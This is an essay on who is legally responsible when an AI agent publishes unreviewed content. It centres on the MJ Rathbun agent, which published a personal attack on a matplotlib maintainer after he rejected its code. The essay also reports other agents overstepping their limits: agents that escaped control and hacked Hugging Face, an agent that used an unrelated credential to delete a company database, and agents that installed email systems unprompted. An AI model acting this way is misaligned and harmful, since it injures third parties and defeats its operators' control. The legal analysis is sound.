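# Who is the speaker when an AI agent publishes content nobody reviewed

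## How an AI agent comes to publish what nobody has read

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to plan steps and carry them out with tools, such as a browser, an email account or a program for updating a website, without being told each step. Its operator is whoever sets it up and runs it, and its developer is the company or project that made the model or the agent software. Some operators give their agents standing instructions and leave them running for days, during which the agents post articles, comments and messages that no person has read. When one of these texts harms somebody, a court has to decide whether the operator, the developer, the site that hosts the text or nobody is responsible. The court would turn first to defamation and agency law, which developed around human speakers who knew roughly what they were saying.

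### The MJ Rathbun case

Matplotlib is a free Python library for drawing charts, maintained by volunteers. In February 2026 one of them, Scott Shambaugh, closed a pull request, a code change proposed through GitHub, from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. The change replaced one function with a faster equivalent in three places, and the agent said this cut running time by 36%. Shambaugh explained his decision in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on his blog. He had found and measured the improvement himself, then written it up as a first exercise for new programmers, which took him longer than making the change would have. The maintainers also wanted a human behind every contribution. They later decided that the speedup was too fragile and varied too much between machines to be worth accepting from anyone.

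The agent responded with a post of about 1,100 words on its own website, which named Shambaugh and blamed the rejection on ego and insecurity. It also published a log of what it had done, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026). According to the log, the agent searched Shambaugh's record of contributions, found at least seven accepted performance changes of the same type, and contrasted his accepted 25% speed-up with its own rejected 36%. It then wrote the attack, put it online, and linked to it in a comment on the closed pull request. The log gives the total time, from code to attack, as two hours, and lists "Research is weaponizable" among the lessons the agent drew.

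Within days, the agent posted an apology, *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned* (2026). Longterm Wiki's copy begins, "I crossed a line in my response to a Matplotlib maintainer." In it, the agent concedes that maintainers have good reasons for the limits they set. The attack, which had already found an audience, stayed online. About a quarter of the comments that Shambaugh saw across the internet took the agent's side, mostly where someone had linked directly to the attack and readers had not seen his account or the full exchange on GitHub.

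Nobody knew at first who ran the agent. About six days after the attack appeared, the operator came forward anonymously and described the project as a "social experiment" to find out whether an AI agent could contribute to open-source scientific software. Shambaugh reprinted much of the statement. The operator had set the agent up on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts and had rotated between models from several providers so that no one company could see everything it did. The agent's task was to find and fix bugs in scientific software and submit the fixes. The operator also told it to build a website and blog often about its work, because reading the blog was easier than receiving messages.

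The operator supervised the agent with replies five to ten words long. When the agent reported that somebody had commented on one of its pull requests, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was published. When told of the bad reception, the operator replied only "you should act more professional". The operator's statement included an apology to Shambaugh, quoted in The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." The operator did not explain in the statement why the agent kept running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and the GitHub account then became inactive.

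The operator also released SOUL.md, the page of plain English that set the agent's character. It opens with "Your a scientific programming God!" Later lines instruct the agent to hold strong opinions and champion free speech, and one reads "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you." Under a heading for the only real rule, the file lists two prohibitions, on being obnoxious and on leaking private material, and then adds "Everything else is fair game." Shambaugh was struck by how tame this was. Getting a model to misbehave usually takes a jailbreak, an elaborate prompt designed to defeat its safety training, and the file contains nothing like that.

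It is also unclear who wrote the file. The misspellings suggest the operator did. The agent may have written some of it, since the file ends with an invitation for the agent to revise it, and the operator could not say when the lines about standing firm and free speech were added. Other lines closely match a ready-made prompt in the *SOUL.md personality guide*, part of the documentation for OpenClaw, the software that ran MJ Rathbun. Both, for example, include "Charm over cruelty" and recommend the same well-placed swear word. Nothing shows how those lines got into the operator's file, but if they came from the guide, the developer, the operator and possibly the agent all helped shape the character that produced the attack.

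### How sure anyone can be that no person wrote it

Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and posted the attack without instruction, review or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human posed as an AI agent throughout.

Much of Shambaugh's evidence is about timing. A reader named Robert Lehmann showed him how to extract the account's activity from GitHub. The data, which Shambaugh published, show the account active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning, with the attack eight hours in. The research and the long posts came faster than a person could have produced them. The agent's posts also use straight apostrophes, while the operator's statement uses curly ones, as if the operator had typed it in a word processor. Finally, the agent apologised and attacked nobody else,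 so it does not look like a troll's tool.

All of this counts heavily against the 5% explanation but much less against the 20% one. A run of 59 hours shows that software was operating the account, but a ten-word message could have set off the attack at any point during it, and outsiders can inspect only the activity on GitHub. The main evidence that no such message existed is the word of an anonymous operator who has good reason to play down their part. The agent posted a comment saying that the operator's guidance came only after the incident, but the same comment said that the agent had deployed itself, and Shambaugh advised against giving it much weight.

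Journalists also had reason to be cautious. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* called MJ Rathbun an "alleged AI agent" and mentioned Moltbook, a social network for AI agents where much of the supposed machine behaviour had turned out to be the work of people. Shambaugh cited a Tsinghua University estimate that 54% of Moltbook's activity came from people.

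Shambaugh thinks it matters little which explanation is true, because under any of them personalised harassment has become easy to carry out and hard to trace. But the difference matters a great deal in law. If the operator ordered the attack or wrote it, the operator is an ordinary human author who used an unusual instrument, and no new question arises. The difficult case is the one Shambaugh thinks most likely, in which the operator set everything up and never saw the words.

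### From standing instruction to public post

MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, a free, open-source program that connects a language model to messaging apps and to the tools on a computer. OpenClaw's documentation lets a reader trace a text from instruction to publication.

OpenClaw keeps an agent's instructions in a folder of text files. According to its *Agent workspace*, AGENTS.md holds operating rules, SOUL.md holds the persona, MEMORY.md holds facts worth keeping, and a dated file records each day's events. A language model retains nothing between sessions, so OpenClaw inserts the main files into the model's prompt each time a session starts. An instruction written once therefore applies to every later session, whether or not the operator remembers it. *Standing orders*, a page of OpenClaw's current documentation, recommends writing in these files what the agent may do, when it should do it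 and what needs approval, and describes the result as "permanent operating authority".

Next, something has to start a session when nobody is typing, and OpenClaw has two mechanisms for this. The heartbeat wakes the agent every 30 minutes, unless the operator changes the interval, and the agent then goes through a checklist and decides whether anything needs doing. The scheduler starts jobs at set times. According to OpenClaw's *Cron jobs (Gateway scheduler)*, it runs outside the model and stores its jobs on disk, so they survive a restart. MJ Rathbun's operator had told the agent to create and manage its own scheduled reminders for almost everything, including checks for mentions on GitHub, so the operator no longer even decided when the agent would work.

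Once activated, the model receives the files, its recent notes and anything new, in this case the news that Shambaugh had closed the pull request. It then generates text, and the program executes any commands in that text. Rathbun's log contains ordinary programming commands. One fetched Shambaugh's public profile, another searched his past contributions, and others saved the finished post and sent it to GitHub. The website ran on GitHub Pages, which turns a folder of files into a public site, so sending the file published the post. The agent then added the comment with the link, but got the address wrong, so it deleted the comment and posted it again.

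None of these commands needed a person to log in. The agent had its own accounts, and the computer stored its credentials, the keys that GitHub accepts in place of a password. These credentials give access to an account without any check on the content posted through it. MJ Rathbun needed permission to publish to blog about its bug fixes, and that permission also let it publish an attack on a named person.

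The Bau Lab, a research group at Northeastern University that runs several OpenClaw agents, has seen milder cases of this. Its *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes agents that installed their own email system when they needed one, though nobody had told them how. One of them, Mira, emailed everyone in the lab before anyone told it to stop.

### Where a person could have stepped in

The operator had several chances to have a person read the agent's posts before publication, and the earliest came with the files that instruct the agent. OpenClaw supplies default versions of these files. An earlier version of its *SOUL.md template* contains the line "When in doubt, ask before acting externally," which does not appear in the file that MJ Rathbun's operator released. An earlier version of OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template*, which sets default operating rules, also told the agent to ask before sending emails,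 tweets and public posts. Under a later version, the agent may freely send any message or post that the user asked for and should ask only before public actions that the user did not request.

These versions carry no dates, so it is uncertain which one the operator started from. Under the older rule, the agent should have asked before posting anything. Under the newer one, whether it should have asked depends on how to describe the operator's request, which covered frequent blog posts and replies to comments but not this particular post. Even the older rule had a gap, because it let an agent "commit and push your own changes" without asking. Programmers routinely upload their work this way, and on a site like MJ Rathbun's, uploading changes publishes them.

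The model may misread or ignore a rule in a text file. An approval gate, which requires the agent to show a person a planned act and wait for consent, is more dependable than such a rule when the surrounding software enforces it, because the model then cannot post without consent. The operator could also have let the agent write drafts but withheld the website credentials. Under either arrangement, the operator would have received the attack as a draft.

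A sample standing order for social media in *Standing orders*, part of OpenClaw's documentation, requires the owner to review all posts for the first 30 days, after which the agent has standing approval. Shambaugh wrote at the time that OpenClaw had come out within the previous two weeks, so such a rule would have covered the attack, but not the same post a month later. The sample also tells the agent never to identify itself as an AI in public, so readers would be unable to tell that nobody had checked the text.

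The operator had later chances to step in while the agent was running. The agent was already bringing comments on its pull requests to the operator, who could have used any of those messages to begin reviewing its work but gave a standing reply that ruled this out. After publication, the operator learned of the bad reception and could have stopped the agent or removed the post that day. An operator who never reads a post may therefore have made a series of choices that left it unread, and much of the legal argument is about how much those choices should count.

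### Three meanings of "speaker"

Asking who was speaking in the MJ Rathbun case may mean asking who composed the words, who published them, or who answers for them. With a signed letter to a newspaper, it is obvious who composed the words, and the other two answers usually follow. When nobody read a post before it was published, the three questions have to be answered separately.

A language model composed the attack, and no person chose its wording. The model worked from files that the operator, the OpenClaw project and perhaps the agent itself had written. The operator switched between models from several companies, so an outsider cannot readily tell which company's model wrote the attack.

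Publishing means putting words before readers, and here the agent, its operator and GitHub were each necessary for that. The agent issued the command, using accounts that existed because the operator wanted it to have them, and GitHub's computers delivered the page to anyone who followed the link.

Who is liable for a statement is a legal question that authorship does not settle. An employer can owe damages for what an employee wrote, and a newspaper for a reader's letter that it chose to print. Software cannot owe anything because it has no legal personality and no money. A month after the incident, researchers who study automated communication set out the alternatives in HIIG's *The bot that bit back* (2026), a post on the website of the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin. They named those who trained the model, those who deployed the agent and those who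 designed the environment in which it spoke. They also separated responsibility for a particular harmful statement from responsibility for building or running a system that can produce such statements, and thought the second better suited to a case in which no human decided what the agent would say. Their proposal changes what the injured person has to prove, from what the defendant knew about the words to how the defendant set up and ran the system.

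In a second episode of the same story, all three roles were filled. The technology site Ars Technica covered the attack in an article containing quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. As with the agent's post, nobody had properly checked what the software wrote. But Shambaugh recounts that the site admitted the error and withdrew the article, and the reporter apologised and took responsibility, so readers knew whom to blame. Shambaugh had nobody to hold responsible for the agent's post, because the one person who might have filled that role stayed anonymous.

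### Defamation and agency in outline

In US law, a person who sues for defamation generally has to prove four things. First, there was a false statement of fact about them, of a kind that damages reputation. Second, the defendant published it, which means communicating it, intentionally or carelessly, to someone other than the plaintiff. Third, the defendant was at fault as to whether it was true. Fourth, the statement caused harm, although courts presume harm for some accusations.

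How much fault a plaintiff must prove depends on who the plaintiff is. A private person normally has to show at least negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. Public officials and public figures have to show actual malice, which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, not that the defendant acted out of spite. Both standards concern someone's conduct or state of mind in relation to a statement, and an operator who has not read the statement has no view on whether it is true.

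Opinion is protected as long as it does not imply false facts. Shambaugh calls the agent's post defamatory, but a court might well treat much of it, such as the talk of ego and insecurity, as opinion. A defamation claim would be stronger if it rested on what Shambaugh describes as obvious factual hallucinations, statements about events that the model had invented.

The law also distinguishes those who spread a statement by how closely they are involved with it. A publisher, such as a newspaper, is liable for the content as if it were its own. A distributor, such as a bookshop, is liable only if it knew or had reason to know that the content was defamatory. Neither category was designed for someone who owns a publishing system, leaves it running and does not read what it publishes.

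Agency law deals with people who act through others. A legal agent, so called here to avoid confusion with the software, acts on behalf of a principal and under the principal's control. The third party is an outsider who deals with the legal agent or is harmed by what the legal agent does. In a shop, the owner is the principal, the sales assistant is the legal agent and the customer is the third party.

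Acts within a legal agent's authority bind the principal. Authority is actual when the principal's words or conduct lead the legal agent to reasonably believe it may act, and apparent when the principal's conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe this. A principal can also approve an unauthorised act afterwards, which lawyers call ratification, and the act then counts as authorised from the start. Separately, under vicarious liability, an employer answers for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even when the employer did nothing wrong.

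In the MJ Rathbun case, the operator would be the principal, Shambaugh the third party, and the software the agent, like the sales assistant. US agency law reserves the agent's role for persons, who can agree to act for someone and can themselves be sued. An AI agent can do neither, so applying these rules to it means arguing by analogy.

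## The view that the operator is the speaker

According to this view, whoever runs an AI agent speaks through it and is responsible for its posts, even if nobody has read them. Bruce Schneier, who writes about computer security, gave a short version of the view in *AI and Liability*, a June 2026 post on his blog Schneier on Security. He argued that AI agents are agents of the person or organisation that deploys them, and that the law should treat them that way. A company is liable for mistakes in summaries written by people it hires, and it has to honour a contract that a human agent signs in its name. Schneier sees no reason to treat the company differently when it gives the same work to software.

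Schneier also argues that if companies were liable for what their employees do but not for what their software does, replacing employees with software would let them avoid liability as well as save on wages. They could stand by the statements that suited them and disown the rest. He accepts that liability may make some agents, such as AI lawyers and media influencers, too expensive to run. He is content with that because he thinks the law has no duty to accommodate systems that nobody can trust.

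Nearly all his examples are companies that publish under their own names to make money. MJ Rathbun's operator, by contrast, was an anonymous individual running an experiment, and the attack on Shambaugh appeared under the agent's name. To hold such a person liable, a plaintiff needs a legal rule as well as a principle. A court could treat the agent as the operator's instrument, treat it like an employee, or find that the operator set it up or supervised it carelessly. Each rule requires different proof, so an operator may defeat one and still lose on another.

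### The agent as an instrument

The Restatement (Third) of Agency is a summary of US agency law that the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, published in 2006. Courts often follow it, though it does not bind them. Under comment e to section 1.04, a computer program can be neither a principal nor a legal agent. It is an instrument of the person who uses it. If it malfunctions, even in a way that neither its designer nor its user expected, the legal consequences for the user are the same as with any other instrument.

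If the operator is the speaker, the plaintiff has little to prove about the relationship between operator and agent. The plaintiff must show that the defendant was using the program and that the post resulted from that use. Similarly, someone who schedules an email for midnight has sent it, even if they are asleep when it goes out. The plaintiff does not have to prove that the agent had authority to post, because the post is the operator's own act and nobody needs their own permission to act.

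Deven Desai, a professor of business law and ethics, and Mark Riedl, a computer scientist, both at Georgia Tech, defend a similar position in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026). They write that an agent in computer science is a tool that adds to what its user can do, whereas an agent in law extends the principal's legal personality, and that using the same word for both obscures the difference. In one of their examples, a business owner tells software to write posts about a new product and spread them over seven social media platforms for two weeks. Few people would look for any speaker other than the owner, even if the owner never opened the posts.

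Desai and Riedl also warn that the more independence the law ascribes to software, the more companies will try to limit their own liability for what it does, much as people already use corporations to limit theirs. They want the companies behind AI agents to stay responsible for their products and services, which could equally mean the developer or the operator.

Comment e determines whose act the post was, but that may not be enough to make anyone liable for damages. A driver whose brakes fail without warning was still driving, but owes nothing for the crash unless they were careless or a stricter rule applies. Similarly, a court could hold that the attack on Shambaugh was the operator's own statement and still require proof that the operator was at fault as to its truth.

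The comparison with older instruments is also imperfect, because a pen or a scheduled email delivers words that a person composed. Desai and Riedl write that an ordinary program has a bounded set of responses, so its makers can analyse it and find the error, while a language model can produce any text. Defenders of the instrument view can reply that the operator chose the tool because it writes its own text.

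### The agent as an employee

Under section 7.07 of the Restatement, an employer's vicarious liability covers work the employer assigned and other conduct subject to its control, even if the work was unpaid. It does not cover an independent course of conduct that the employee did not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. Comparing an AI agent to an employee is attractive to plaintiffs because an operator would be liable even if they had tested the agent and monitored it closely.

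MJ Rathbun's operator had told the agent to submit fixes, blog about the work and answer comments by itself. If a human assistant with those duties published an angry post about a rejected fix, there is a fair chance the post would count as part of the job, even if the job was done badly. An employer would normally reply that the assistant was pursuing a private grudge, but an operator would find it harder to say this about software, which has no life outside the task its operator set.

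Section 7.08 makes a principal liable for torts, including defamation, that a legal agent commits with apparent authority while dealing or communicating with others. The rule fits a company whose AI agent posts from the company's account, since the company has given readers reason to think that the agent speaks for it. It fits the case of MJ Rathbun poorly because the operator stayed hidden, so readers had seen nothing from the operator that could have made them think the agent spoke on the operator's behalf.

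A deeper difficulty with the employee analogy is that vicarious liability passes one person's wrong on to another, and software cannot commit a legal wrong because it owes nobody a duty. Desai and Riedl call it a mistake to equate software with a human agent. Besides the missing consent, they point out that agency law disciplines legal agents with the threat of lost pay, damages and liability for unauthorized deals, which has no effect on software. To use the analogy, a court would have to imagine a person in the software's place and ask whether that person would have committed defamation.

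Some practising lawyers still expect courts to use agency law. Frankfurt Kurnit, a US law firm, predicts that judges will ask whether the person or company that deployed the agent authorised what it did. Its main US example is *Mobley v. Workday*. Workday's AI tools screen job applicants, and a federal court in California let discrimination claims against the company proceed on the theory that it was the employers' agent. But Workday is a company, which can make agreements and be sued, so the case does not establish that a program can itself be a legal agent.

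### Careless set-up and supervision

Under section 7.05 of the Restatement, someone who conducts an activity through a legal agent is liable for harm caused by their own negligence in selecting, training, retaining, supervising or otherwise controlling that agent. Because the negligence is the principal's own, this liability applies even if the legal agent acted outside the scope of the job. An operator could object that this section, too, assumes the agent is human.

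A plaintiff can rely on ordinary negligence law, which covers the careless use of things as well as people. The California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI and liability, sets out the state's general rule that everyone is responsible for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care "in the management of their property or person". The rule has no exception for amateurs, and a program running on the operator's own virtual machine is at least arguably under the operator's management.

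To win, the plaintiff must show that the operator owed a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable operator would have, and that this failure caused the harm. Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to examine how a business chose its AI vendor, whether it tested the agent before use, whether it monitored the output and kept people involved, and how it responded to incidents.

The case against MJ Rathbun's operator would begin with the persona file, which included instructions for the agent to hold strong opinions and stand up to humans. The operator also let the agent publish without consent, discouraged it from asking questions, and left the attack online after hearing how badly people had reacted. The plaintiff could cite an older version of OpenClaw's default rules as evidence that asking before posting was a familiar and easy precaution, while the operator could cite the looser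 version that replaced it.

Frankfurt Kurnit warns that running a fairly autonomous agent with little oversight may seem reasonable now but negligent later, once good practice has settled. Currently, when a damaging statement causes the injury, US courts generally apply defamation rules even if the plaintiff calls the claim negligence, because otherwise anyone could avoid the protections for speech by changing the label. Evidence of poor supervision would therefore have to bear on whether the operator was at fault regarding the truth of the post.

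### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The decision people most often cite for operator liability is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), which concerns a refund. Jake Moffatt was looking on Air Canada's website for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on 11 November 2022, the day their grandmother died, and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. According to the decision, the chatbot replied that passengers who had "already travelled" could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to a page on the same website that ruled out claims after travel.

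Moffatt booked the flight, booked a flight home five days later, and applied for the reduced rate on 17 November. Months of emails followed. In February 2023 Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chatbot's reply, and an Air Canada representative admitted that the reply contained "misleading words" but pointed to the link. The airline said it had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. It refused to refund the difference, though it says it offered a C$200 coupon.

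Moffatt asked the tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, for C$880. Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The phrase is Rivers's reading of the defence, although Schneier and others quote it as the airline's own.

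Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and rejected it. The chatbot was just part of the website, and Air Canada was responsible for all the information there, whether it came from a fixed page or the chatbot.

That made the promise Air Canada's statement, but to establish negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt still had to prove that the airline owed a duty of care and carelessly made an inaccurate statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Rivers found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because Moffatt was its customer. The airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and it could not explain why customers should check one part of its website against another. Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, for a total of C$812.02 with interest and fees.

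Rivers used the instrument argument to decide whose statement it was, treating the chatbot as part of the airline's equipment, then looked for negligence before making the airline pay. Rivers did not use the employee analogy, even though Air Canada had grouped the chatbot with its agents and servants.

The decision carries little weight as a precedent. Business Law Today notes that it did not come from a court. Rivers decided it on written submissions, and an employee represented the airline. In an email discussion among legal academics that month, Daly (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, explained that this tribunal generally does not allow lawyers to represent the parties. Another participant, Steve Hedley, thought the analysis superficial. Kelvin Low thought the result must be right, since people may use any technology to make statements but should expect liability if the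 statements mislead.

A fourth participant, Barry Allan, wondered whether Air Canada had taken its argument from defamation law. Courts in England, and he thought in Canada, had held that Google was not responsible for search results produced without human intervention. An operator facing a defamation claim would want to make that argument, but nobody developed it before the tribunal.

It is also unclear whether the case involved a language model. The exchange took place a few weeks before the release of ChatGPT, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. Desai and Riedl point out that many chatbots only match keywords and fill in templates. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian lawyer's commentary, treats the ruling as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

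Unlike Moffatt, Shambaugh was not a customer and did not rely on anything the agent wrote. His complaint is about what other people read. The point about websites applies fairly well to the agent's blog, which the operator had asked for, but less well to its comments on GitHub, which the operator does not own. Air Canada's chatbot also appeared on a site with the airline's name on it.

### The defence that California removed

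California has dealt with the "separate entity" argument by statute. Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, added section 1714.46 to the California Civil Code. It bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". A California Legislature analysis gives the example of defamatory content, where a defendant might otherwise argue that the system's independence absolved them.

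The law firm Baker Botts describes the prohibition as "narrow but targeted". The statute does not make operators liable for everything their agents do, and the plaintiff still has to prove a tort. Defendants keep every other affirmative defence and may offer evidence about causation and foreseeability. Under the text in Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46* (2025), they may also offer evidence of comparative fault, meaning someone else's share of the blame. If California law governed a case like Shambaugh's, the operator could not plead that the agent had acted alone, but could still argue that nobody could have expected the attack, that a fault in the model produced it, or that the post was protected opinion.

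The barred defence and the permitted one may be hard to distinguish. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of *AB 316* (2025) explains that autonomous systems can behave in ways that neither developers nor deployers can foresee, so courts may struggle to apply ideas such as foreseeability and blame. An operator who may not argue that the agent acted by itself can therefore use much the same evidence to argue that they could not have foreseen what it did. AB 316 prevents operators from ending a case at once by pointing to the agent's autonomy, but it leaves open how far the agent's unpredictability excuses them.

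### The FTC chairman's position

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency responsible for consumer protection, also regards agents as instruments. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that Ferguson promised to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026. Zweifel-Keegan quotes his reasoning in *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP. If someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, Ferguson said, nobody would respond, "Oh, what do we do about the tool?"

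Ferguson was talking mainly about AI companies. That summer, agents that OpenAI had failed to contain properly had hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Ferguson said that when companies claimed a system had escaped human control, records of its instructions and actions later showed that it had done as it was told. Within days, BNN Bloomberg's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), a Reuters report, described an industry-wide investigation into AI laboratories. OpenAI had both built and run the agents that hacked Hugging Face, so nobody had to choose between developer and operator.

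Ferguson's example fits an operator who orders an attack. It fits MJ Rathbun's operator less well if they asked only for a blog and replies to comments, as they maintain. In that case, the agent published the general kind of thing its operator had requested, but the operator had not requested that content. Audit trails could help by showing whether the operator sent the agent a message before the attack.

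Ferguson wants to try existing law before new legislation. Brinsa, who writes on corporate AI, notes that no rule, statute or court ruling backs Ferguson's remarks. The FTC's powers over unfair and deceptive practices concern commerce, so they would probably not reach a hobbyist's blog. In 2024, as a commissioner, Ferguson dissented from the FTC's case against Rytr, an AI writing service that could generate fake reviews. He thought a provider should be liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that the customer would use the product to break the law. That reasoning shifts responsibility from developers towards the people who direct the software.

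Attributing an agent's acts to someone may still leave a gap in the law. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee that agents do not act independently of their creators, but that the main federal hacking statute requires a person to "intentionally access" a computer. A prosecutor could therefore attribute an agent's act to its operator and still be unable to prove that the operator intended the access. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House was relying on lawsuits to keep AI safe and Congress was drafting bills, while experts doubted that US law covered rogue agents.

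### Why choose the operator

The first policy argument for treating the operator as the speaker is that whoever gains from an agent's work should also bear the losses it causes, rather than leave them with a stranger. This is persuasive for a business that saves the wages of a communications team. It is weaker against MJ Rathbun's operator, who was contributing unpaid fixes to free software, though they still got the experiment they wanted and a blog that meant they didn't have to read messages.

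The operator's control over the agent is a better reason, and it applies equally to companies and individuals. An operator decides which accounts an agent can use, whether it must ask before acting and how often anyone checks on it. Brinsa illustrates this with an accident at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. In April 2026, a coding agent there ran into a problem with a credential, found another credential in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's main database in about nine seconds. PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules, but the credential allowed the deletion and the cloud provider didn't ask for confirmation. An agent's abilities depend more on its access than on its instructions, and the operator usually grants that access.

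Brinsa, however, divides responsibility among the developer, who decides whether a product asks for confirmation by default, the deployer, who connects it to accounts and data, and the user, who makes the immediate request. At PocketOS, the cloud provider's missing confirmation step also mattered. MJ Rathbun's operator was both deployer and user, which makes blame easier to divide, but OpenClaw's developers wrote the defaults.

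There is also a practical argument that an injured person can pursue the operator more easily than the model. To blame the model, Shambaugh would have to discover which of several models wrote the post, obtain records from its developer and show what was wrong with a system whose possible outputs nobody can list, whereas to blame the operator he would need only a name. Desai and Riedl expect online services to be able to identify the operator, because the services require accounts, payment details or access keys and have their own reasons to trace abuse.

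Operators can be hard to identify. MJ Rathbun's operator came forward by choice but still gave no name. A court can order companies to disclose account records, but that takes a lawsuit and money, and the records may lead to a false identity or to someone who cannot pay. The operator is still likely to be easier to find than a defect in a model, though in this case not by much.

### The hobbyist who could not have known

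An individual who installs a free program and asks it to fix bugs can object that they could not have foreseen it would post a personal attack. This objection is strongest against a negligence claim. If a court treats the agent as an instrument, the post is the operator's act whether or not the operator foresaw it, though foresight may matter when the court considers fault. Under the employee analogy, the court would ask whether the post was part of the agent's job.

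Negligence law generally asks whether a reasonable person would have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred, not the exact words that caused it, and it holds beginners to the same standard as everyone else. By February 2026, it was well known that language models make up facts. Someone who tells a model to hold strong opinions, refuse to be bullied and blog often about its dealings with other people can foresee that it might publish something false and hostile about one of them. An operator who cannot predict what an agent will write has a reason to read the text before it is published.

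How much an operator should reasonably read depends on how the effort compares with the harm it could prevent. In 1947 Judge Learned Hand proposed a formula that US courts still use, under which a person is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Reading the attack on Shambaugh would have taken about five minutes, so even a small chance of serious damage to his reputation would justify the effort. Reading every comment from an agent that works through the night takes far more time and removes much of the point of having one. An operator could reduce the burden by reviewing only posts that discuss a named person.

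Some expert opinion supports the hobbyist. Desai and Riedl argue that safety training makes defamatory output unlikely from most available models without "some concerted effort" by the user, and they cite research in which malicious users had triggered all the harmful behaviour seen in OpenClaw agents. An operator who believed this would have had reason to worry less. But if Shambaugh's account is right, MJ Rathbun's operator made no such effort, and the agent published the attack anyway.

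The date therefore matters. In early February 2026 OpenClaw was only weeks old, and a newcomer could plausibly say they had never heard of an agent attacking someone who rejected its work. The attack and the instructions behind it then became widely known. A hobbyist who now gives an agent a similar character and an unsupervised blog would find it much harder to say the result surprised them.

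## The view that the developer should answer

Some people think the law should look first to those who build the models and software behind an AI agent, because they determine how it behaves when its operator leaves it alone. In the attack on Scott Shambaugh, MJ Rathbun's operator supplied a page of instructions and sent replies a few words long. Other people built almost everything else. AI companies trained the models, and the OpenClaw project wrote the software that posted the text on a public website.

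"Developer" can mean the model developer or the software developer. They control different things, so a claim that works against one may fail against the other. A model developer shapes what the model tends to write. A software developer, such as the OpenClaw project, decides which tools the model gets and when it has to ask a person before using them.

### What a developer can change

An operator can tell an agent to be polite, but the model may not follow the instruction. A model developer can train the model to refuse to write attacks on named people, and a software developer can make the program hold every public post until somebody approves it. Either change reaches every operator who installs the new version. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should place a loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, because that party then has a reason to take precautions.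 Thousands of hobbyists cannot each test a language model for hostility, but the company that trained it can do it once before release.

The persona file in the MJ Rathbun case supports this argument. Shambaugh noticed how tame it was and found no jailbreak in it. If fairly ordinary instructions were enough to produce the attack, the operator did much the same as other hobbyists would have done, and the unusual part was the model's response to a rejected pull request. A model developer would reply by asking how many agents with similar files had attacked nobody.

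The OpenClaw project could also decide whether agents should ask before posting. It later relaxed its default rule about asking, so a plaintiff could argue that the project knew of the precaution and had already adopted it. The change may, however, have come after the attack on Shambaugh.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, made the case more simply at a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026. He called agents "a product" and said that when a recklessly made one causes serious damage, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible" (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026). His examples were a crashed hospital emergency room and a bank whose customers could not get their money. LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* also quotes him complaining that AI executives admit their product is out of control and then immediately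 deny responsibility for it.

A developer can make hostile posts rarer across all agents, but it knows nothing about any particular post. Probably nobody at the model companies or the OpenClaw project had heard of Shambaugh when the attack went online, while the operator at least knew which project the agent was working on. This matters because the available legal claims vary in how much they require a defendant to have known what the post said.

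### Defamation, negligent design and defective products

A defamation claim treats the developer as the speaker. Publication, one of the four things a plaintiff must prove, is harder to establish against a developer than against an operator. The model developer's computers sent the text of the attack to the operator's virtual machine, where no person read it, and sending words only to a program does not count as publication. Shambaugh would have to argue that the model also issued the commands that put the text online, or that the developer should have expected the model's output to reach the public.

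The OpenClaw project has a better defence on this point. Its program ran on the operator's machine, so the project never handled the text. In this respect it is like a printing press maker, which does not publish its customers' newspapers.

To win a negligent design claim, the plaintiff must show that the developer owed them a duty of care, that a reasonable developer would have designed the system differently, that the different design would have prevented the harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm. The plaintiff need not show that anyone at the company knew about the post. But as with operators, courts tend to apply defamation rules when a statement caused the damage, so evidence of poor design would mainly help prove fault.

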